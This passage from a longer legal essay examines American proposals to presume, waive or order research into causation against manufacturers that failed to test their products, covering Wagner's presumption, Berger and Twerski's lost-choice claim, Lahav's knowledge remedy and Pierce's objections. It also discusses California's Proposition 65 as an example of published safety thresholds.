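Wagner suspects that some judges also relax the causation rule when a defendant has deprived the claimant of evidence, and *Elam v. Alcolac* is one of her examples. Unlike jurors, judges can explain their decisions, so other firms can learn from them more easily. A firm deciding whether to test a solvent learns little from the Havner verdict. It would have to guess whether a jury decades from now will be angry enough to overlook weak evidence of causation, and whether an appeals court will uphold the verdict.

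## Proposals to presume, drop or order proof of causation

If jurors and judges sometimes relax the causation rule for firms that did not test, the law could do so openly, and firms would know what to expect. Since the mid-1990s, American legal scholars have proposed several ways to do this. Some proposals would presume that an untested product caused the claimant's illness. Others would let the claimant recover without proving causation, or would make the firm pay for research that could settle whether the product caused the illness. Each proposal would sometimes make a firm pay when its product had harmed nobody. They differ in how much the firm pays, who gets the money and what justifies the payment.

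### A presumption against firms that did not test

In her 1997 article, Wagner proposed that a manufacturer's treatment in court should depend on how much safety research it had published before it began selling the product. A claimant would have to prove only that the manufacturer had not done even a minimum of testing, that he came into contact with the product through normal or foreseeable use, and that he suffered a serious harm that the contact might have caused. The court would then presume that the product caused the harm. The "might have caused" requirement is easy to meet, because the link only has to be not biologically implausible given the existing information, which would usually include at least the chemical's structure.

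The man with kidney cancer could meet all three requirements. Nobody tested the solvent, he cleaned engine parts with it for ten years, and it is not absurd to think that a solvent could damage the kidneys. He might not need to prove his dose. Wagner suggested that courts could require exposure that creates a cancer risk above one in a million, or one in 10,000, but if nobody has the data to work out the risk, any more than trivial concentration would be enough.

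The firm could rebut the presumption by convincing the jury that its solvent is harmless. It might test the solvent after the man sued, or rely on evidence about closely related chemicals. It could also argue that something else, such as smoking, was to blame. The firm would bear the burden of persuasion throughout, so it would lose on questions that science cannot answer as well as on those that its own testing would have answered.

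Wagner's proposal does not make clear what happens if the firm commissions a study only after the man sues, and the study puts the chance that the solvent caused his cancer at 30 percent. Wagner wrote both of a "benign" product and of rebutting the presumption of causation. If the firm has to prove the solvent harmless, it pays him and every other solvent worker with the disease. If it only has to disprove causation in his case, it wins.

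If a firm had done the minimum testing, the ordinary rules would apply and the claimant would have to prove causation, even if the test results were bad. Wagner thought that for most chemicals the minimum might, for the time being, be a single laboratory test on bacteria that cost $2,000 to $4,000. She conceded that a firm with a bad result could stop testing there and expect almost no liability, because courts demand much more evidence than one bad screening test. She accepted this weakness because the penalty for falling below the minimum is so large that firms need to know exactly what the minimum is. A rule that also specified which bad results called for which further tests would be much harder to state clearly. The firm would at least have to publish the bad result to avoid the presumption.

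A firm that did comprehensive testing, roughly what regulators require for a new pesticide or drug, and found a low risk would be immune from suit. It would keep the immunity even if later research showed the product was harmful, so some people the product injured would get nothing. Wagner replied that making firms pay for remote risks they could not have discovered is unfair and discourages useful products. She also expected the immunity to lead to more research and eventually fewer injuries. But few firms would earn it, because comprehensive testing could cost up to 100,000 times as much as minimal testing. The immunity would therefore mainly benefit industries that regulators already require to test.

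The new rules would not apply for five to ten years, and only exposure after that would count, so they would not help the man in the example. The delay would give firms time to run the tests or withdraw dangerous products. A court cannot easily create such a delay because it decides the case in front of it, but it could say in passing that later courts should adopt the rule. A legislature could set a date, but Wagner doubted that one would, because manufacturers are well organised and the people who might one day fall ill are not. She suggested capping damages, perhaps at 10,000 times the firm's "unjust enrichment", to keep some firms from bankruptcy. If unjust enrichment means the cost of the skipped test, a firm that saved $3,000 would pay at most $30 million.

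Wagner estimated that a basic test of every untested chemical in commerce, at least 36,000 of them, would cost a little over $100 million, compared with an average of $231 million to test a single new drug. Small companies might need grants. To stop firms from using competitors' research for free, she would require each firm to buy the right to use another company's study, share the cost of a study with other firms or run its own. She thought a flood of lawsuits was unlikely, because any firm could avoid the presumption cheaply and most people with a claim never sue.

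### Who would collect under a presumption

If the solvent were harmless, about 10 of every 100,000 workers would still get kidney cancer, and the presumption would make the firm pay all ten unless it could persuade a jury that the solvent did not cause their cancer. In states that allow such claims, Wagner would also count fear of illness, the cost of medical checks or a raised risk as harm, so the other 99,990 workers could sue too.

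She accepted that this might amount to a "punitive charge" but thought it justified. Economists recommend penalties larger than the harm when compliance is cheap and violations are hard to detect. Both are true of a firm that skips a $3,000 test for a disease that appears decades later. She also expected firms to overpay only temporarily, because they would soon run the test. Finally, she thought juries might already be punishing firms this way. This is her weakest argument, since juries may be wrong to do so, although a predictable penalty is better than an unpredictable one.

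None of this explains why a man whose cancer has nothing to do with the solvent should collect the money. A possible answer comes from the legal scholar Neil Komesar, whom Wagner cites. He thought that victims with a lot at stake enforce safety rules more reliably than officials, who may be short of money or under an industry's influence. On this view the payment is partly a reward for bringing the case. That justifies paying someone with cancer, who has a strong motive to sue, better than it justifies paying thousands of healthy workers.

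Geistfeld (2001), in *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation in Tort Law*, agreed that the ordinary rule gives manufacturers too little reason to do research, but denied that this justifies changing it. The best incentive would come from making firms pay even for dangers that nobody could foresee. American tort law mostly does not do that, so research is evidently not its overriding goal. He also thought that tort law aims to treat wrong verdicts against claimants and against defendants as equally bad. Since untested substances are often harmless, shifting the burden of proof would make more of the wrong verdicts fall on defendants who had done no harm. Wagner could reply that a firm that skipped a test is not blameless even if its product turns out to be safe, but only where the test was inexpensive and clearly specified.

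### Half payment and an adverse inference

Two years before Wagner, the law professor Heidi Li Feldman made a similar but less detailed proposal. She argued that courts should act against manufacturers who could not remove "strong uncertainty" about what their products cause. According to *Uncertainty and Informed Choice* (Berger and Twerski, 2005), she proposed either moving the burden of proof to the firm or making it pay half of the claimant's losses.

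The table compares the half payment with a presumption for three untested solvents. It assumes that a complete lack of studies counts as strong uncertainty, that every worker with kidney cancer sues, and that the firm cannot rebut the presumption. Under the ordinary rules, the firm would pay nothing in any row.

| | Kidney cancers per 100,000 workers | Cancers the solvent caused | Full awards under a presumption | Half payments, counted as full awards |
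|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless solvent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Weakly harmful solvent | 14.3 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| Strongly harmful solvent | 25 | 15 | 25 | 12.5 |

Half payment gives the right total only if the solvent doubles the risk. It halves the overpayment when the solvent is harmless, but the maker of the strongly harmful solvent pays for 2.5 fewer cancers than it caused. Each victim of that solvent also gets only half of their losses.

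Allan Kanner, whom Wagner quotes, wanted courts to take the duty to test before sale more seriously, either by shifting the burden on causation or by telling jurors to "draw an adverse inference from this failure to test". The adverse inference is a much weaker remedy than shifting the burden, because it would have little effect in an industry where hardly anyone tests. In 2001 the legal scholar McGarity argued for linking a firm's culpability to the proof of causation. His proposal is broader than a rule about testing, because a firm can also be culpable for hiding results or attacking researchers.

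No American court or legislature appears to have adopted Wagner's presumption or Feldman's half payment. The closest cases Wagner could find are *Haft* and *Elam v. Alcolac*. In both, the defendant had ignored a specific obligation, and neither court had to decide how to treat a firm that had never tested a chemical.

### Paying for a lost choice

Margaret Berger, the evidence scholar who had followed the Bendectin cases, proposed in 1997 that courts stop requiring proof of general causation. A firm would instead be liable, subject to several defences, for failing to test its product adequately or to disclose information about possible hazards. In a passage that Geistfeld quotes, she described a pattern in mass litigation in which the company did not test properly at first, kept quiet when problems appeared, and did no further research when it got bad news. On this view, failing to investigate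 and warn is equally wrong whether or not the product later proves dangerous.

But the claimant would still collect for the illness, so someone whose cancer would have happened anyway could receive as much as someone whose cancer the product caused. If the wrong is that a firm kept people in ignorance, it is odd to measure the damages by a disease that the ignorance may not have contributed to.

Berger's 2005 article with Aaron Twerski, a specialist in product liability, avoids this mismatch by proposing compensation for a different injury. Berger was a critic of *Daubert*, the decision that told federal judges to screen expert evidence, while Twerski was broadly sympathetic to it. They agreed that claimants would go on losing for lack of proof of causation, and they looked for a claim that did not need it.

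Berger and Twerski based their argument on a right that courts already recognise. Patients are entitled to know about the serious risks of a treatment so that they can decide whether to accept them. A company that conceals a risk deprives the patient of that decision when she takes the drug, whether or not it later injures her. Yet courts award her nothing unless she proves that the concealed risk caused her injury. Berger and Twerski concluded that this makes her right to choose worthless when the science is uncertain. They proposed compensating her for the distress of having lost the choice, but not for the injury.

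They limited the claim to drugs in cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody knows whether the drug caused the harm, and nobody is likely to find out.
- The drug relieves discomfort or improves the patient's way of life and does not treat a disease.
- A patient who knew of the alleged risk would almost certainly have refused the drug.
- The company knew of the risk, or would have learned of it from reasonable testing, and did not tell the patient or her doctor.

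The claimant must also have suffered the kind of harm that the company should have warned about.

One of their examples is Parlodel, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1980 to stop milk production in women who were not going to breastfeed. Reports then linked the drug to strokes, but most courts rejected the evidence of causation as too weak. The company resisted a warning about strokes, and in 1989 the FDA asked it to stop selling Parlodel for this purpose, because no drug had proved better than aspirin and a supportive bra. Probably few women would have taken it if they had been told all this.

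Berger and Twerski would let a court consider kinds of evidence that judges often reject as proof of causation, such as doctors' reports of bad reactions, animal studies and a drug's chemical resemblance to a known poison. Each may be weak alone, but together they can show that a risk was serious enough to mention, which is all the claimant would have to prove. Her damages would rise with the seriousness of the risk, and rise further if the company had concealed it in bad faith. Berger and Twerski considered paying her in proportion to the added risk, but rejected this because in these cases nobody knows how large it was.

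They admitted that case law on such a claim was sparse, but found support in *Canesi v. Wilson* (1999). A New Jersey doctor wrongly concluded from a urine test that his patient was not pregnant and prescribed Provera, a drug to bring on menstruation. The standard reference book for doctors warned that the drug might cause birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs. When the patient turned out to be pregnant, two doctors told her not to worry. Her child was born with malformed limbs, though it later emerged that there was no evidence Provera causes this defect. The state's highest court rejected her informed consent claim because she could not prove that the drug caused the defect. But it let her sue for the lost opportunity to end the pregnancy, her child's medical costs and her own distress.

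Berger and Twerski call the analogy with their own claim "almost exact", but the two claims differ in whether the lost choice would have changed the outcome. If the mother had known about the warning and ended the pregnancy, as she said she would have, she would not have had a child with that disability, whether or not the drug caused it. A woman who took Bendectin without a warning might have had exactly the same child if she had refused it.

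### Bernstein's Bendectin test

Their other main example was Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, which David Bernstein thought a disastrous choice. His *Learning the Wrong Lessons from "An American Tragedy"* (2006) applies their four conditions to the drug. By 1977, when the first mother sued, fourteen epidemiological studies had found no link between Bendectin and birth defects. Her main evidence was 86 reports to the FDA of other children born with limb defects after their mothers took it. But about thirty million women used the drug, and around 10,000 of their babies would have had limb defects by chance alone.

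He also worked out what jury mistakes could cost. About 240,000 of those babies would have had heart defects by chance. If all their mothers sued over the lack of a warning and 90 percent of juries correctly found no risk worth mentioning, more than 20,000 mothers would still win. At $50,000 each, the maker of a safe drug would pay over $1 billion.

Far fewer than 240,000 mothers would sue. If one in ten did, liability would be about $120 million, still a large sum for omitting a warning that would have been misleading. That figure depends on juries being wrong one time in ten, and Bernstein feared that they would do worse. Under the proposal, jurors could hear experts say that the drug caused a child's injuries and then learn that the judge had thrown out that part of the case. They would have to decide calmly whether the company should have disclosed a small risk, knowing that the family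 would get nothing if they found for the company.

A company facing such claims might warn of everything, and patients could not then tell which warnings matter. Warnings can also do harm. Bernstein cites a study finding that hospital admissions for severe pregnancy sickness doubled in the United States and Canada after Bendectin left the market. Admissions later fell in Canada as doctors began to prescribe a generic version that arrived in 1989, but not in the United States, where women still could not get it. He reports that at least seven women had abortions because they feared the drug had harmed the fetus. The FDA had argued in another case that federal law bars state courts from requiring a drug warning that the agency considers baseless, though most federal courts had not accepted this.

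Berger and Twerski answered the charge that their claim pays people whom the drug did not harm by saying that the payment is for anguish. A mother may spend her life wondering about a pill she would have refused. Studies of large groups can show that a drug rarely, if ever, causes a defect, but they cannot prove that it did not cause one in her child. This argument takes the anguish seriously, but it would equally cover a mother whose fear comes from a false rumour. Bernstein also asked why, if the injury is to a woman's dignity, only those with injured children should collect. Berger and Twerski had given a practical reason, which is that courts have always limited claims for emotional distress to stop them multiplying. That is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a right that is supposed not to depend on physical injury.

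His criticism damages the example much more than the idea. He conceded that a drug like Parlodel might support a narrower version of the claim, but he still opposed it because he did not trust juries or hired experts to assess risk. A court could exclude Bendectin by insisting on real signs of danger, as the authors' own account of a serious risk seems to require. But they believed Bendectin qualified, and a judge applying their test might agree.

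The man who used the solvent could not bring this claim, since it covers only certain drugs. Even if it were extended to solvents, he would need some evidence of a risk that the maker should have mentioned, and there may be none for a chemical that nobody has studied. Geistfeld suggested a similar claim for products in general, based on the maker's failure to warn that the product *might* cause cancer. His example was a chemical known to cause cancer in animals. A firm that never ran the animal study would have nothing to disclose except that it had not done the study.

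### Making the defendant pay for the research

A presumption and a claim for lost choice can both end a lawsuit without establishing whether the product is dangerous. Lahav (2020), in *The Knowledge Remedy*, proposed that courts order defendants that had behaved badly to pay for independent studies of the harm they may have caused. She compared this with two existing remedies. In an accounting, a court makes someone who manages another person's money show what became of it. In medical monitoring, a firm that has exposed people to a poison pays for check-ups to catch disease early.

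The law professor John Goldberg, who reviewed her article for Jotwell, listed the conditions he thought she had in mind. There must be some evidence that the defendant broke a duty to the claimant and may have harmed the claimant. The information that would settle the matter must be unavailable even after a diligent search, and the defendant must be better able to produce it.

Her main example is the litigation over C-8, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. It began with a West Virginia farmer, Earl Tennant, whose cattle were dying beside a creek that ran from a DuPont landfill. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, learned from DuPont's documents that the company had known since the 1980s that C-8 might cause cancer. DuPont had moved women who were or might become pregnant away from the chemical, but had decided not to study the danger further. The existing human evidence on birth defects came from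 seven women who had worked with C-8. Two of their children had defects, but seven women were too few to support a conclusion.

When the residents sued as a class in 2001, the trial judge ordered DuPont to pay for testing their blood for C-8. An appeals court reversed the order because each side normally pays to gather its own evidence. Lahav thinks the appeals court misclassified the request, because the residents were seeking a remedy for pollution they had already shown to be wrongful, not payment of their legal expenses.

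DuPont settled after the US Environmental Protection Agency sued it and the courts let the residents use damaging emails from its own lawyers. About 69,000 residents then gave blood samples and health information. The two sides jointly appointed a panel of independent scientists, who reviewed the existing studies and ran their own. Both sides agreed in advance that DuPont would concede general causation in later lawsuits and pay for medical monitoring if the panel found a "probable link" between C-8 and a disease, and that the residents would give up their claims if it found none. The panel found a probable link for six diseases, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer, and about 3,500 people sued. Lahav puts the cost of the community study at $107 million, far more than the $20 million that Cecot gives, probably because the larger figure includes the blood sampling.

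Both sides had committed to accept the findings before anyone knew the results, so neither could reject them later. A court could order a company to pay for a study, but it would be much harder to make thousands of residents give up their claims if the study found nothing. Without the residents' promise to do so, the firm takes all the risk, because it pays for the research, loses the argument if the results are bad, and may still face lawsuits if they are good.

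Lahav also relies on a case about Harvey Aluminum, whose plant in Oregon opened in 1958 among cherry orchards. The growers sued over its fumes, won at trial and got an order for better pollution controls. On appeal the company offered tests showing that its emissions had fallen, but it took the measurements in a month when the plant was shut. The appeals court allowed a new trial at the company's expense, and the trial court then made the company advance money so that the growers could study pollution controls at European plants. The company paid under a court order rather than a settlement, but the case supports Lahav only in part. The research was into how to cut the fumes, and the company's own experts had already accepted at trial that the fumes were probably damaging the crops.

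### Objections to ordering research

In the C-8 settlement, DuPont conceded only that the chemical *can* cause the six diseases. A resident with kidney cancer still had to show that C-8 caused it, and some of the 3,500 who sued must have had cancers that would have happened anyway. An order for research does not by itself compensate these residents, and it makes the company pay scientists for a study even if the product is harmless. Lahav replies that the study is a public good, which benefits everyone although no one person has enough reason to pay for it. The company also benefits if the chemical proves safe, since it no longer has to fight lawsuits or clean up its emissions.

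Whether that is a good bargain depends on how many people were exposed. Suppose ten men with kidney cancer each had a claim worth $1 million against the solvent's maker. A $20 million study would cost the firm twice as much as paying all of them in full. The study would make sense only if many more people had used the solvent or were still using it. DuPont's chemical, by contrast, had reached tens of thousands of people through their drinking water.

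Goldberg objected that a remedy is supposed to answer a wrong that the claimant has proved, whereas the claimants Lahav has in mind need the research because they cannot prove one. Even courts that order medical monitoring know that the substance is poisonous, which is not known in Lahav's cases. He concluded that Lahav was proposing a new right, not a new remedy for an old one. Judges can choose among remedies more freely than they can invent rights. If he is correct, the proposal would have to come from a legislature or from a court willing to say that a firm owes people an investigation of the risks it exposes them to.

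Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020) is much more hostile and accuses Lahav of circular reasoning, because she describes people as injured by products while complaining that they cannot prove it. This is fair criticism of how she sometimes writes, but it does less damage to the remedy, since a court can order a study without first knowing whether the product causes harm. The circularity is a bigger problem for a presumption, which would compensate people as if causation were already known.

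It also disputes her claim that studies cost too much for claimants. Plaintiffs' lawyers have funded research in several mass litigations, and researchers can now search national health databases, such as those of Denmark and Sweden, quickly and cheaply. These databases work best for drugs, because they record who received a prescription, and are much less useful for finding out which mechanics used a particular solvent. Lawyers also fund studies when they expect thousands of clients, which does not help a sick man suing alone. Schachtman Law suggests protecting claims that would expire during the research by letting claimants ask a manufacturer whether it believes that its product causes a given disease. If the manufacturer said no, it could not later argue that people who were already ill had sued too late. This reform would cost little and would help even if courts rejected Lahav's proposals,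 but it would not produce any research.

Wagner proposed a presumption in 1997, but her 2023 paper, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, builds on Lahav's idea instead. It focuses on firms that control what scientists know about their products, sometimes because that costs less than giving up a profitable but harmful activity. Wagner argues that liability rules should make corporations disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. Her 1997 scheme was more vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because the manufacturer would run the tests that protected it. She recognized the danger at the time and suggested detailed testing protocols and government-certified laboratories. A panel like the one in West Virginia, which both sides choose and the company pays for, addresses the problem more directly.

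Neither of Lahav's two cases produced a court order that survived appeal and required an objecting company to pay for research into whether a product makes people ill. The C-8 study came from a court-approved settlement, which DuPont accepted only after dead cattle, incriminating emails and a federal investigation had made its position very weak.

The man with kidney cancer has nothing comparable. He can show that the maker skipped its tests, but he has little else to make a judge suspect the solvent. If a judge did order a study, he might wait years for the results. The C-8 class action began in 2001, and courts were still scheduling trials for 2020. Even if the study proved that the solvent causes kidney cancer, he could lose on specific causation. People still using the solvent would gain the most from the study.

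## Deciding how much testing is enough

The solvent's maker ran no tests at all, so it would lose under any rule that penalises firms for not testing. Most firms are harder to classify, because they have run some tests but not every test that might have been useful. A court or legislature that treats tested and untested products differently has to decide how much testing is enough, and firms have to know the answer before they sell their products. The American law professor Richard Pierce (1998), in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, thought this problem was fatal to the proposals Wagner and Berger had published the year before.

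### A lawsuit over orange juice and coffee

Pierce imagined Tom Smith, who has cancer and probably less than three years to live. Tom never smoked or breathed asbestos, but every morning for ten years he drank a small glass of Florida's Natural orange juice and a small cup of Starbucks coffee. The juice contains d-limonene and the coffee contains caffeic acid, both of which cause cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists compare such hazards using a HERP score, which is a person's dose as a percentage of the dose that gives tumours to about half of a group of rodents. Both chemicals score 0.04. Alar, a pesticide that had caused a public controversy, scores 0.002, a twentieth as much.

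Tom could easily show that either drink *might* have caused his cancer, and Wagner and Berger would require little more of him on causation. Neither company could prove that its drink was harmless or that something else had made him ill. Pointing out that the chemicals occur naturally would not help, because tobacco and asbestos are natural too. The companies' only remaining defence would be that they had tested enough. Tom could also sue the producers of his bread, beer, lettuce and peanut butter, because these contain chemicals that cause cancer in animals too.

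Pierce gave three examples of what a court might demand. The table's last column multiplies each by the 38,818 synthetic chemicals he counted as untested and unregulated.

| Level of testing | Cost per chemical | Cost for all 38,818 |
|---|---|---|
| Salmonella assay, a laboratory test on bacteria | Under $10,000 | Under $390 million |
| Tests required under the Toxic Substances Control Act | $300,000 to $700,000 | $12 billion to $27 billion |
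| Tests required for a new drug | About $231 million | About $9 trillion |

Nine trillion dollars was roughly the annual output of the American economy. Pierce acknowledged that the drug figure may be too high because it includes basic research and drugs that never reached the market, but he added that costs had risen since the period it covers.

He expected juries to demand at least as much testing as for a new drug. Courts had often held that drug companies that had satisfied the FDA had still not tested enough, and a few such verdicts would frighten other manufacturers. More testing can always reveal something more about a product, but jurors are not trained to weigh that knowledge against its cost, and tend to sympathise with a sick person suing a large company. On this basis he estimated that Berger's proposal would cost at least $10 trillion and Wagner's about $5 trillion.

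Many firms would withdraw their products instead of paying. Shoppers could still buy apples, Pierce wrote, but probably not apple pie. People would eat fewer fruits and vegetables, and more would get cancer as a result. New chemicals, which he thought were safer on average than old ones, would reach the market more slowly. With 1.3 million cancer diagnoses and at least 117,000 babies born with serious defects each year, courts might face over a million cases annually.

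The estimates in trillions depend on juries holding bakers to the same testing standard as drug companies. The decisions Pierce cites involve drugs, whose makers already had to test extensively, so they are weak evidence of how much testing a jury would expect from a bakery. The figure of a million cases is also an upper limit, because most people with a possible claim never sue. His narrower point is more persuasive. Under the ordinary rules, a jury's mistaken finding that a firm tested too little usually does no harm, because the claimant must still prove causation. Without that requirement, the mistake would decide the case.

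### A fixed list of tests

Pierce's objection applies most directly to Berger, who would have let juries decide whether a firm had tested enough. Wagner proposed a national checklist of required tests, so that a court would only have to compare the list with what the firm had done. She thought Congress could settle the list most definitively. Until it did, judges could put together a rough version from agency regulations and National Academy of Sciences reports.

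She considered a more refined rule that would make each firm keep testing until its results showed no significant risk. A firm with unclear results would have to keep studying the people exposed to its product. She preferred this rule in theory but doubted that scientists could agree on which results should lead to which further tests. They had not yet agreed on what counts as an "endocrine disrupter", a chemical that interferes with hormones. The parties would also litigate over when a firm could stop testing. A fixed list of required tests would be clearer, so she accepted it even though it would demand too much testing of some products and too little of others.

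Wagner proposed the Salmonella assay, a cheap bacterial test, as an interim minimum. Researchers take bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need, expose them to the chemical and count how many regain the ability through mutation. A chemical that causes many mutations may also cause cancer. More than 80 percent of the chemicals that test positive cause cancer in rodents, but the test misses over half of rodent carcinogens and cannot detect birth defects or nerve damage. When Wagner wrote, no comparably cheap test for those harms existed.

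Most of Tom's lawsuits would fail under this version. If the juice company had run the assay and published the result, Tom would have to prove that orange juice gave him cancer, and he couldn't. He would have the presumption only against firms that had skipped a test costing about $3,000. Wagner also suggested that the reform might start with only part of the market, such as substances covered by the Toxic Substances Control Act. That statute excludes food, so Tom could not then use the rule against the juice company.

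It is less clear what a coffee company would have to test. Wagner's estimate of a little over $100 million counts each untested chemical once, but coffee is a mixture that contains at least nineteen known animal carcinogens. If every ingredient of every product needed a separate certificate, the cost would be much higher, though still far below $5 trillion.

### Whether firms would stop there

Pierce found the inexpensive minimum level of testing defensible and agreed with Wagner that legislatures and agencies should set it. But he disagreed with her expectation that a firm whose chemical failed the test could stop testing at little risk.

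Pierce thought this would not last. A single positive or inconclusive study of exposed people can be enough to get a claimant before a jury, and jurors would be angry with a firm that saw a warning sign and did nothing. Wagner herself had argued that juries and some judges relax the causation requirement in cases against such firms. Under her distinction, a firm with no reason to suspect its product would face a presumption of causation, while a firm whose product had failed a cancer test would not. Pierce also expected courts to find this illogical and extend the presumption to both. That is a serious risk if judges create the rule themselves, but a legislature could write the distinction into a statute.

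If he was right, firms would spend heavily, or withdraw products, because of results that are often false alarms for people. Researchers find rodent carcinogens by using enormous doses. In the study that linked saccharin to cancer, the animals got the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day. About 900 substances cause birth defects in animals, but scientists believed that only 30 of them do so in humans. (Some of the others may simply never have had a proper study in humans.)

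His $5 trillion estimate for Wagner's proposal assumes that about half of the untested chemicals would fail the assay, because half of the substances tested so far have caused cancer in animals. But the assay misses more than half of rodent carcinogens. If 19,409 of the 38,818 chemicals cause cancer in rodents, the assay would catch at most about 9,700 of them. At least 80 percent of the chemicals that fail are rodent carcinogens, so no more than about 12,100 chemicals, under a third, would fail. Testing all of those further would cost up to $8.5 billion at the level of the Toxic Substances Control Act and up to $2.8 trillion at the level of a new drug, so the total depends much more on which follow-up tests courts demand than on how many chemicals fail.

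Neither Pierce nor Wagner had evidence about what firms would do after a bad result. If firms stopped testing, as Wagner expected, the rule would no longer encourage tests just when they were most useful, although regulators and university scientists would at least know which chemicals to study next.

The man with kidney cancer might not benefit from the rule even if the solvent were dangerous. If the solvent were one of the many carcinogens that the assay misses, its maker would get a clean result for $3,000 and have no reason under the rule to pay for a rodent study. The man would again have to prove causation without any research.

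### California's published limits

California's Proposition 65 shows how a published threshold works in practice. A business must either warn people about a listed chemical or prove that their exposure is low enough. The threshold for cancer is a limit on added risk, while for reproductive harm the exposure must be no more than a thousandth of a dose that has no observable effect. These thresholds define safe exposure rather than adequate testing, but firms still need to know what they are.

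The state was not required to calculate the limits for each chemical, and at first it did so slowly. In 1991 a scientific committee recommended that it estimate how strongly each listed carcinogen causes cancer. The philosopher Carl Cranor, a member of the committee, reports in *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* (2008) that one such estimate had taken between half a year and five years of a person's work. Officials sped up the process by calculating potency directly from an existing database of animal studies, which let them do about one chemical a day. In 1994 they issued about 140 estimates together. The limits based on these estimates are called "safe harbour" levels.

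For 74 of the chemicals, the state could compare the quick estimate with an earlier, more thorough one, and in 86 percent of those cases the two were within a factor of 7.4 of each other. So if the quick method gave a limit of 10 micrograms a day, the thorough one would usually have given something between 1.4 and 74. California's thorough estimates differed even more from the federal Environmental Protection Agency's thorough estimates for the same chemicals.

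Cranor also modelled the costs to society and found that quick estimates for every chemical were better than careful estimates for a few. This supports Wagner's preference for clarity over refinement. But Cranor assumed that between 60 and 100 percent of the chemicals that cause tumours in animals also cause them in people, and Pierce thought the true share was far lower at the doses people receive.

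When a limit exists, a firm can defend itself by measuring exposure. According to the National Law Review, the limit for lead as a reproductive hazard is 0.5 micrograms a day, and a court dismissed a claim about a brown rice product after accepting the defendant's calculation that consumers would get 0.01 micrograms. The law firm Mintz (2015) reports that the manufacturers also met their burden of proof in a case that an environmental group brought in 2011 over lead in baby food. Mintz calls it one of the few cases in which such a group has had to litigate what triggers the duty to warn.

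A firm can also challenge the science. Baxter, a maker of medical products, sued for a declaration that a listed chemical in its products posed no significant cancer risk to people. The California Court of Appeal agreed in *Baxter v. Denton* (2004) that the company had proved this on the balance of probabilities. The judges thought Baxter had faced a "Hobson's choice" between giving a false, stigmatising warning and risking penalties. Few small firms could afford to bring such a case.

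### Reformulation and testing

The best-known benefit of Proposition 65 is that companies have changed their products to avoid a warning. In *Proposition 65*, her written testimony to the California Assembly, Claudia Polsky (2017) put the number in the thousands. Her examples include lead in ceramic plates, foil seals on wine bottles and linings of children's lunch boxes. Cranor mentions mercury in nasal spray and lead in power cords. Polsky had helped to enforce the law for the state, and neither she nor Cranor offers a count or a comparison with other states. The examples are still believable, because a company that removes the lead from a foil seal no longer has to warn anyone or defend a lawsuit.

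A firm can reformulate a product without learning anything about safety. It can replace a listed chemical with one that nobody has studied and that may be no safer, as happened with the hair dye in Wagner's example. Cranor quotes a California deputy attorney general, Edward Weil, who said companies had learned that keeping a chemical off the list saves "a lot of headaches". One way to keep it off is to never run the study that would put it there, so Proposition 65 may add to the penalty for knowledge that Wagner described when a chemical is unstudied.

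### Warnings and settlements

A business can also comply by posting a warning without measuring anything. According to Polsky, business groups negotiated a generic warning with the state in 1988 that protected them from lawsuits and did not have to name the chemical. Signs spread across California saying that a car park or a building contained something known to cause cancer, and people learned to ignore them. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Questionable Information* objects that restaurants had to warn customers about olives, bread and chicken because they contained traces of substances that cause cancer in rodents. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) issued new rules in 2016 to make warnings more specific. OEHHA's *Businesses and Proposition 65* says the agency discourages unnecessary warnings, but posting one is usually cheaper than doing a study.

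The other complaint is about lawsuits by private parties, who keep a quarter of the penalty if they win. A group called Consumer Cause sued dental companies that had not warned patients and staff about the mercury in silver fillings. The trial judge ended the case before trial because the group had not shown that a warning was needed. In *Consumer Cause, Inc. v. SmileCare* (2001), the California Court of Appeal reversed because the companies had to produce evidence of their exemption first, and they had not. Justice Vogel wrote in dissent that the group had admitted having no evidence of an unsafe exposure, and that the ruling encouraged "a form of judicial extortion".

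Defending a product in court can be expensive even for a company that wins. In *DiPirro v. Bondo* (2007), a company proved at trial that its product was exempt but could not recover its lawyers' fees, according to the California Court of Appeal. Steptoe's *Can Your Company Use the Safe Harbor Defense to Escape Liability* claims that many companies settle even when they know their exposures are legal, because a settlement costs far less than a trial. Steptoe is a law firm that defends such companies, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the incentive it describes is real.

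California has tried to screen out bad claims without moving the burden of proof. A private plaintiff must now give the Attorney General expert evidence of the violation before suing, and notify the Attorney General's office of any proposed settlement. Polsky recalls that when she worked in that office, her colleagues often told plaintiffs that a case lacked merit, and the plaintiffs typically dropped it.

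Published limits also reduce disputes, though perhaps less than one might expect. DEA, a chemical in some cosmetics, joined the list of carcinogens in 2012 without a safe-harbour level. Bloomberg Government's *CA's Proposition 65 Safe-Harbor Level Adds Clarity for Businesses* reports that private enforcers have since served over 1,400 notices of violation about it, more than 1,300 of them after January 2023. The missing limit therefore caused little trouble for a decade. It probably made each notice harder to answer, but something else must have caused the surge.

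California has had a case similar to Tom Smith's lawsuit. Proposition 65 exempts chemicals that occur naturally in food, which should protect orange juice. Coffee is different because roasting the beans creates acrylamide, a listed carcinogen. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other sellers had failed to prove that their coffee qualified for an exemption. OEHHA then adopted a regulation in 2019 declaring that coffee's cancer risk was not significant. The episode fits Pierce's prediction that a court would get such a case wrong, and his argument that agencies should decide these questions instead. But the sellers faced a warning label and fines, not compensation for every coffee drinker with cancer.

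In 2025 a federal court held that making businesses warn about acrylamide in other foods violated their freedom of speech, because nobody had proved that acrylamide in food causes cancer in people. Steptoe's *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update* cites the ruling to dispute OEHHA's claim that Prop 65 had usefully led firms to reduce acrylamide. A presumption against untested products would avoid the free speech objection, since it does not make firms tell their customers anything.

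Enforcement under Proposition 65 also depends on what is easy to detect. Polsky notes that enforcers rarely know what is in a product, so they concentrate on the few chemicals that are cheapest to test for. Some industries face repeated lawsuits while others with equally worrying ingredients face none. Wagner's checklist would make violations much easier to find, because a claimant who knew which chemical he had used would only need to look for a published test result. But a firm that hid its ingredients could still hide its failure to test them, and a firm that had published a clean result from an inadequate test would be safe.

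## The EU presumption of defect

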